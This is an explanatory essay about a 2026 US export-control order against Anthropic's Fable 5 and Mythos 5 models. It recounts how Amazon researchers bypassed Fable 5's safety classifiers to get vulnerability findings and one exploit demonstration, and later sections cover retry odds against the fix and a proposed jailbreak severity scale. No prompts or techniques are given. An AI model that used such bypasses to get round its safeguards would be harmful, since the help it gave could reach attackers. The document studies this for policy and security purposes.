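Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the company's strongest hacking models to fix their own software. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look dangerous.

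Both models came out on Tuesday 9 June. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), another source on Anthropic's side said only that officials had known the date and had not objected.

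Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a source who said Amazon was responding to an administration request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies phoned officials.

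On Friday morning Bessent, Susie Wiles, Sean Cairncross and others met to decide what to do. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company received. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., mentioned a "national security threat" without details, and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down. Officials also told Politico that they could not reach Dario Amodei because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false".

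Amodei eventually joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials but failed to persuade them that the bypass was minor. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that President Trump had approved the export-control order.

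### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday and met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted a letter in which Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress", but noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

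On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis of his letter by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to impose the licence requirement again "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

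Anthropic gave its own account of the bargain the same day. It had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for their own tests. Only the classifier dealt with the reported bypass. The promises gave the government a larger part in Anthropic's future releases, which is useful for safety, but an administration seeking more control over the company would have asked for much the same.

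### The legal tool

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export, which takes effect at once and without public comment. Such letters are fairly routine, and Egan notes that Commerce has often sent them to chip companies to stop sales to specific customers in China, but the breadth of this one was new. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg story, quotes the central sentence, which required a licence for transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

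The letter is lawful only if an AI model is something Commerce can control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology, rather than its weights or source code. A Biden-era rule covered weights, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing it in 2025, saying it would have stifled innovation.

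The order also depends on counting use of the model as an export. Fable 5 users send prompts to a remote computer and get answers back, but the weights never leave that computer. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would let the department control remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

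The government could reply that handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States already counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the technology must actually be released to the person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that using a model amounts to release, because a rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. It objects that the same rules exempt finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

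*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better legal theory. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer might qualify if it helped someone build attack software. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face. But this theory covers only dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter also blocked harmless uses, such as a Canadian asking Fable 5 to proofread an email.

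The letter's legal grounds were also narrower than the ban. Lutnick cited a power in the 2018 Export Control Reform Act to put interim controls on emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. Lutnick also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some factual basis for concern about such users, but knows of no precedent for restricting all foreigners on that basis. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

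Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, before any court had ruled.

The order's shaky legal basis is weak evidence of a political motive. Congress has passed no law for stopping the release of a dangerous model, so a sincerely alarmed official would also have used whatever power was available. The legal basis does suggest that the stated reason, foreign military intelligence, was incomplete. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 altogether, and an export control was a way to get that result without a law authorizing them to order it. An American criminal could misuse a jailbroken model as easily as a foreign spy, so the real reason may have been a general fear of hacking. The order would then have been a pretext in the legal sense,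 but it could still have been a safety measure.

### The administration's account

David Sacks, who by then advised the president from outside the White House staff, gave the most detailed public defence of the order that weekend. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

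Officials who spoke anonymously complained mostly about Anthropic's attitude. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios of a "lack of seriousness" about the release, and said none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Lawrence reported that a senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in how it reacted to the warning. A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

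A regulator may reasonably treat a company that dismisses a warning as more dangerous than one that investigates it. But the deadline weakens the complaint against Anthropic. The company could not have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so if its account of the call is right, "fix it or withdraw it" left withdrawal as the only option. Amodei could have paused Fable 5 for a weekend while his engineers looked into the report. That would have been much less disruptive than the 18 days that followed, though he could not have known that on Friday afternoon.

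In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, said under questioning in the House that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter, as they usually do licence applications, and that the law did not require them to.

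Barely a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's denial if the bypass was the only reason. The denial is more plausible if officials were already worried about the models. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get Anthropic's earlier Mythos model. The company later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The firm named in press reports denies any such link, and a source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off one telecommunications customer when the government asked. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also traced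 the order to fears about who had gained access to Mythos.

Unlike the jailbreak story, this explanation accounts for Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had got around safeguards that Mythos 5 mostly lacked, so their finding was no reason to restrict a model that Anthropic already gave only to chosen partners, whereas a fear that the wrong partners had it would be. That fear would also explain why Lutnick wrote about diversion to foreign militaries, and why Mythos 5 came back first to organisations on a list that he could change at any time. However, the evidence comes from anonymous officials. Gizmodo's *The White House was reportedly ready to go after Claude Mythos* also cautions that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the *Post*. A story in which the trouble began weeks earlier makes Amazon's tip look less decisive.

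### Anthropic's account

Anthropic published its reply within hours of the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that Lutnick's letter contained no details of the national security concern. Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, but it complained that the government had not supplied the evidence or explained why it was alarming.

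Anthropic said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It also said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass.

Anthropic later tested the second claim more fully and reported on 30 June that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Amazon's most worrying result was the one piece of code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

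Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the most important evidence in Anthropic's favour, because it comes from the department that issued the order and covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick signed it. But CAISI's opinion is known publicly only through Anthropic's account. It is also more puzzling in light of Kessler's testimony that CAISI is where Commerce assesses such risks. The two accounts could both be true if CAISI judged the model very dangerous and its safeguards very good.

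### What the bypass showed about the danger

The retests are good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not dangerous in themselves, because a hacker who could get the same code from Haiku 4.5 gained nothing from Fable 5. The retests are weaker evidence about whether the same trick, or a better version of it, could have unlocked abilities that only a Mythos-class model has.

*AISN #75*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, focused on the possibility that people could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic itself had decided that the version without strong safeguards was too risky to release to the public. If the safeguards were easy to bypass, the newsletter argued, Fable 5 might pose foreseeable risks large enough that a government would step in if another technology posed them. The argument is sound, and it came from a group that usually sides with Anthropic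 on the need for regulation. But it depends on how easy the safeguards were to bypass, which the newsletter did not claim to know.

Anthropic responds that the bypass never reached anything dangerous. Its classifiers block plainly harmful requests, such as a request to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones. They also block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which the company had made wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers bypassed the block only on requests within this margin. Even if that is correct, they showed that people can get past that part of the safeguards.

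Testers could settle this by trying the technique many times on harder tasks that weaker models fail and seeing whether Fable 5 complies. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, and CAISI's reported verdict suggests that government testers found none either. Neither has published results in enough detail for others to check.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised on international export controls for hacking tools, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic sent it to her. She wrote for her company, Luta Security, that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She concluded that the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive help, the kind programmers need to find a flaw, repair it and check the repair. She thought nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's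 classifier then blocked the technique almost entirely, so she was too pessimistic about a fix, but it did make the model worse for defenders, as she had predicted.

Even with the fix, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, if the classifier blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect the blocked attempts. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts consider such safeguards impossible for any current model, and the government lifted the controls without them.

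### The open letter

On Sunday 14 June a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. More than 80 people signed at first, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, and more than 100 had signed later, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* also asked the government to commit to an open and scientific process for judging AI risks.

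They argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the reported jailbreak only enabled code review that defenders do every day. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they also said that AI had been writing working exploits at superhuman speed and skill since the previous year.

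The signatories know the subject, and most of them work for neither Anthropic nor the government, so their view deserves weight. They also use these models at work, so losing access affects them directly. If Moussouris is right that she was the only outside expert to see the Amazon paper, hardly any of them can have read it. They also contradict the company they were defending. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at hacking than any other model and withholds it for that reason, while the signatories say it isn't special. If they are right, Anthropic has exaggerated the danger, as Sacks has long said, but if Anthropic is right, officials had more reason to worry about Fable 5's safeguards than the signatories suggest.

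Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that he had used a less powerful Claude model to carry out a complete ransomware attack on a machine in a demonstration. He meant this as an argument against restricting Fable 5, but it could equally support stricter safeguards on the older models.

### OpenAI's launch that month

Critics asked why the government had left similar models alone. The order did not cover GPT-5.5, though that model could find the flaws in Amazon's report. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. This answer is coherent if the danger is what a jailbreak might unlock, since a weaker model has less to unlock. It was also convenient at the time, because only Anthropic had released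 a model at that level.

The test came within two weeks, as OpenAI prepared to launch GPT-5.6. OpenAI called the flagship version its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the model roughly matched an earlier Mythos model on one evaluation of exploiting flaws while using about a third as many output tokens. The offices of Cairncross and Michael Kratsios asked OpenAI to limit the launch to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that they did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

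| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the government did | Ordered a licence requirement three days after release | Asked for a limited launch before release |
| Penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None stated |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody | A small group of partners whose names OpenAI shared with the government |
| Length of the restriction | 18 days | About 13 days, from 26 June to a general launch planned for 9 July |

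OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. The White House cleared the wider launch in early July after technical tests, as Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

The delay of OpenAI's most important product is the best public evidence that officials were applying a standard based on what the models could do. OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration than Anthropic was. It had made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. If the June order had been only a way to hurt a political opponent, officials would have had little reason to delay a friendlier company's product.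 They might have done so to look consistent, since by then they had faced nearly two weeks of complaints about singling out Anthropic. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before the order.

The differences between the cases can be explained without favouritism. OpenAI had not yet released its model, and it agreed to the limits, so officials had no product to recall and no refusal to overcome. OpenAI called its restriction voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but it is doubtful how free that choice was, as the company had just watched the government take a rival's models away. Kessler told the House in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. The comparison therefore weakens the claim that officials restricted only Anthropic, but it cannot show whether they would have given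 OpenAI 90 minutes too.

### Politics, safety or both

The feud with the Pentagon is the strongest reason to suspect a political motive for the order. Pete Hegseth celebrated it, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who supports some controls on frontier models, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about whether security was the real concern. Two months later, a federal judge found that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic had been retaliation.

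But Hegseth's department did not issue this order, and there is no public sign that he took part in the 12 June calls. Bessent and Wiles, who helped decide the response, had already supported some government oversight of frontier models. Even Sacks, Anthropic's most persistent critic, wrote that weekend that the administration valued the company's technical abilities and thought the problem "should be easily resolved". He could have been trying to calm investors, but officials acting on a grudge don't usually predict a quick resolution.

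Amazon's role also counts against a purely political explanation. It had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic, so a false alarm would have been expensive. But Amazon also has competing interests, since it develops its own models and sells cloud services to the government. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. His warning is therefore evidence that the concern was real, but it doesn't explain why the government acted against one company. The other callers are harder to assess because nobody has named them, and any who competed with Anthropic had a motive to complain.

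The end of the controls fits the safety explanation too. The Pentagon defended its blacklisting in two courts for months, whereas Commerce lifted its order after 18 days, once Anthropic had changed a safeguard and made some promises. An administration that wanted to cripple Anthropic could have kept the order in place much longer while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the administration also had other reasons to settle. Cody thinks the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while similar abilities remained available elsewhere, and foreign governments were objecting. Lawyers at Spencer Fane noticed that Lutnick addressed his final letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than Amodei, which suggested to them that the two sides had negotiated around a personal quarrel.

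Most likely, officials were sincerely alarmed and distrusted Anthropic too much to accept its explanation. Their distrust came partly from the feud, the disagreement over who had access to Mythos, and Amodei's manner on the phone. This would explain why the order was hasty and ended quickly. It would also mean that politics influenced the decision but wasn't its purpose, because the same report about a company that officials trusted might have led to a weekend of engineering meetings instead. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that AI companies will now have to keep watching for "creative" enforcement. That concern is fair whatever the motive was, since a company can't prepare for a standard that depends on how much officials trust it.

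### What remains unpublished

Amazon has not released its researchers' report, so the public knows its contents only through Anthropic, Moussouris and officials. Publishing the exact prompts could help attackers. Amazon could instead publicly summarize how much effort the bypass took and which tasks it unlocked, and let a few more outside experts read the full report.

The government has published even less. It has not released the evaluation that Kessler described, the NSA's opinion of Amazon's findings, or CAISI's tests of the safeguards. The evaluation's date matters because one from early June would support Kessler's statement that the order did not rest on a phone call, while one written after 12 June would look like a justification made up afterwards. The records of the pre-release tests would show whether officials had approved Fable 5, as the source close to Anthropic said, or had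 merely not objected to it.

Commerce has not publicly explained why it thinks remote use of a model is an export, or how that view fits with the three advisory opinions still on its website. It has also not published its list of organisations approved to use Mythos 5 in June. Neither the government nor Anthropic has disclosed the terms of the company's commitments, so outsiders cannot tell what Anthropic would have to do, or fail to do, for the controls to return.

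## How to separate political motive from safety evidence

Suppose a health inspector closes a restaurant whose owner once sued him. He may be retaliating, and the kitchen may also have rats. The lawsuit is a good reason to review his other decisions, but someone has to check the kitchen to find out whether it has rats.

In disputes over AI safety, too, a danger can be real or not, and the person who acts on it can be sincere or have another motive, so there are four possible combinations.

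| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials are sincere | They restrict a model that could help criminals break into banks | They misread a harmless test result and restrict a safe model |
| Officials have another motive | They restrict a dangerous model because they dislike its maker | They exaggerate a danger to punish a company |

Officials can act from a political motive when the danger is real, or honestly restrict a model that isn't dangerous. These two cases are easy to overlook, and they need different remedies. If officials restrict a dangerous model out of spite and leave a friendly company's equally dangerous model alone, cancelling the order would end the unfairness but expose the public to both models. It would be better to extend the restriction to the second model. If honest officials misread a harmless test result as a sign of danger,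 replacing them would achieve little, because their successors would also need a better test.

The same table applies to companies. A developer that asks for a strict rule may want to hold back its rivals, but the rule may still prevent a disaster.

### When the source of a claim matters

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Examples are arguing that Dario Amodei's warnings must be false because Anthropic would profit from new rules, or that Fable 5 must have been safe because the administration disliked Anthropic.

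The source of a claim matters when the only evidence for it is the speaker's word. Anthropic reported that government testers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, and the Commerce Department told Congress that it had evaluated the danger before acting. Neither has published the tests, so believing either statement means trusting an interested party.

Motive also matters when the speaker chose which evidence to release. Suppose a developer tests its safeguards in ten ways and they fail in three. If it publishes only the seven successes, every result it reports is true, but readers will think the safeguards are much better than they are. An official who releases only the three failures would mislead readers in the other direction. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many tests there were.

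A motive makes a person's claims weaker evidence, and sometimes no evidence at all. Someone who would raise the alarm whether or not there was a danger gives no information by raising it, but that is no reason to conclude that the danger doesn't exist.

### A calculation with odds

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. It is simplest with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

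Suppose the government restricts one company's model but not rivals' equally capable models. Suppose also that the probability of this is 0.8 if the motive is political and 0.3 if it isn't, since sincere officials may lack the time or evidence to act against everyone. The first probability is about 2.67 times the second, so someone who began with even odds should now put the probability of a political motive at about 73%.

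These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often political and sincere officials spare a company's rivals. The answer depends heavily on them.

| Probability of politics at the start | Chance of sparing rivals if political | Chance of sparing rivals if not | Probability of politics afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 91% |
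| 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% |

The fourth row is probably closest to the situation in mid-June 2026. No other company had released a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's, so officials sincerely concerned about safety might well have left the weaker models alone.

Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The first row assumes that officials would treat a rival equally with probability 0.2 if their motive were political and 0.7 if their safety concerns were sincere. On those assumptions, a 50% probability that the motive was political would fall to 22%. Politically motivated officials might also have restricted OpenAI only to look consistent, and raising the 0.2 to 0.4 to allow for this gives 36%.

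None of this changes the odds that the model is dangerous, because officials who spare a company's friends do so whether or not the model can break into a bank. The likelihood ratio for the danger is therefore 1.

Many people believe in a danger partly because the government acted on it, and they have to revise their view if the act turns out to be political. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that a jailbreak is dangerous. Sincere officials would restrict the model with probability 0.6 if the jailbreak is dangerous and 0.1 if it isn't, so news of an order raises the estimate to 60%. If the officials would have issued the order whether or not the jailbreak was dangerous, the order is not evidence of danger, and the estimate should return to 20%. It should not drop to zero, because the original reasons for the 20% haven't changed.

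Pieces of evidence must also be independent for their ratios to be multiplied. If three newspapers print the same anonymous official's story, counting the ratio of 2.67 three times would raise a 50% probability to 95%, even though all three reports rely on one source.

### Eight checks

Some evidence bears on the danger and some on the motive, and a few kinds bear on both.

| Check | What to ask | Bears mainly on |
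| --- | --- | --- |
| Published evidence | Can outsiders read the results and the method? | Danger |
| Independent replication | Has someone with no stake got the same result? | Danger |
| Comparison with other models | Can an attacker already get the same help elsewhere? | Danger |
| Equal treatment | Do companies with similar models face the same rule? | Motive |
| Proportion | Does the remedy fit the size and kind of risk? | Motive |
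| Timing | Did the evidence come before the decision? | Motive |
| Statements against interest | Has anyone said something that costs them? | Both |
| An end | Does the restriction stop when the danger does? | Motive |

Some claims are much easier to replicate than others, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). If an AI model finds a complete attack on a code and the attack runs in a few hours, its finders can share the program so that anyone can test whether it recovers secret keys. If the model has only made an impractical attack somewhat faster, nobody can check the result by running the attack. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts still have to confirm that it proves the theorem that matters.

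Models need to be compared under identical conditions. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be broken cheaply. The government had restricted the two models whose safeguards held. A strong hacking model with good safeguards can be more dangerous than a weaker one with poor safeguards, so this doesn't prove favouritism towards xAI and Google. FAR.AI also published its results in late July, after Anthropic had added a classifier, so they don't show how Fable 5 would have done in June.

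The motive checks can mislead too. A remedy that is far too broad may reflect spite, or officials may have had only an afternoon to act and no better law to use. Timing is stronger evidence, because an assessment written after the decision can't have caused it, though officials may have known the facts before anyone wrote them down. A statement against interest is more credible only if it actually hurts the speaker. A company that admits to a small flaw may be trying to look candid about larger ones.

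### A company's claim and a government's order

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its researchers had used a Mythos model to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. One was HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day break many of today's codes. The other was a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full version.

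Anthropic had two reasons to exaggerate, since impressive results help it sell Claude and alarming ones support its case for regulation. These motives hardly matter for HAWK, because a sceptic with the program can run the attack on a weakened version of the scheme within hours. Readers depend more on expert reviewers for the AES result. Anthropic also wrote that neither finding affected any system in use, which made the announcement less dramatic. The claim does well on the checks for danger, so Anthropic's motives need little attention.

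The June 2026 order does badly on the same checks, because neither Commerce nor Amazon has published its evidence and the best comparison with other models came from Anthropic. The evidence on motive is mixed. The order was much broader than the danger it cited and came during the feud with the Pentagon, which suggests a political motive, but OpenAI soon faced a similar restriction and the controls ended after 18 days. Outsiders can therefore say more about why the government acted than about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

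### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that "jailbreak" covers everything from a trick that produces one rude sentence to one that unlocks a whole class of attacks. Nearly every model has some jailbreaks, so if any jailbreak justified a ban, the government would have to ban nearly all of them. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April. The analysis also cites Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, in which the company disclosed that the institute had jailbroken single exchanges within hours and longer autonomous tasks within days.

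On 30 June, the day Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic said it was drafting a shared scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published a fuller draft after Fable 5 returned. Assessors score a jailbreak in four ways.

| What assessors score | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | Even experts work much faster, with severe consequences |
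| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

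Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used piece of software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have scored high. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, even though the model would behave identically, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

It is sensible to score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers already have, but the score could then fall while the total danger rose. If several companies release models that are equally good at hacking, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what the others offer, especially if some have weak safeguards. A government that used the scale would also have to track what attackers already have.

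The scale might have prevented some of the confusion in June. If Anthropic's retests are right, the bypass that Amazon found offered no capability gain and would score CJS-0. Officials could then have used evidence to debate that score instead of arguing about whether Amodei was taking the problem seriously. Anthropic promised to start work immediately on a fix for the most severe jailbreaks, but the draft does not tie any level to a government response, so it leaves open when a government should step in.

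One objection to the scale is that companies wrote it. Under a draft led by Anthropic, the jailbreak that led to Anthropic's ban would probably score zero. That may be the correct score, but Anthropic had a strong incentive to make capability gain the first test. The scale also covers only what a jailbreak has done, whereas officials were worried about what a better version might do.

Outside testers already have reason to distrust how developers handle their reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* says developers often provide no clear way to report a jailbreak to the right team, so the testers had to use personal contacts. Anthropic has an open reporting channel for hacking but a restricted programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The testers attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government intervened over hacking.

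Other industries have let companies help write their standards. Technology firms helped develop the first version, in 2005, of CVSS, a public scoring system that security teams use to rate software flaws. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares rating jailbreaks with rating software flaws. CVSS works tolerably well because anyone can apply its formula and publish a different score from the vendor's. Outsiders often can't do this with an AI jailbreak, because the method is secret or the developer controls access to the model. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style rating in November. Companies therefore still had the lead in writing the standard.

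CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, and match the response to the severity. Reproducing variants would address the concern that a reported jailbreak could be improved. CNAS also scores depth, meaning whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long autonomous task or only for a single exchange. Anthropic's draft doesn't measure depth separately.

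The policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a few powerful developers write their own standards with almost no oversight. It proposes that federal agencies set hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle germs, with required safeguards for each level. These levels could fill gaps in companies' own frameworks, which sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

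A government-run scale would have the opposite weakness, because the administration scoring the jailbreaks would be the one that stopped CAISI from publishing and blacklisted Anthropic. Who applies the scale probably matters more than who writes it. If a company team, a government team and an outside evaluator scored the same jailbreak separately and published their scores, readers could see a bias in any one of them. If honest teams kept giving scores two levels apart, the scale would be too vague to use as a threshold.

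### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026, secrecy blocked most of these checks. On 2 December the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of classified systems to switch quickly to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to resist quantum computers. AI companies had privately told the government about new weaknesses in codes in use today. Reports followed that the NSA had asked the companies to stop looking for more.

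The fullest account comes from two unnamed sources in a Reuters story, which Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what customers can do with commercial models, and let the agency see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

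VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirms the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). So even the claim that the act happened depends on anonymous sources, whereas in June people could at least read about Commerce's letter.

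The companies have confirmed part of the danger. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

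Two rival companies have reported similar discoveries, which is a weak form of replication. It would be stronger if the public knew whether they had found the same weakness. VandeHei reports that the companies haven't broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Outsiders can't quickly check that claim by running a program.

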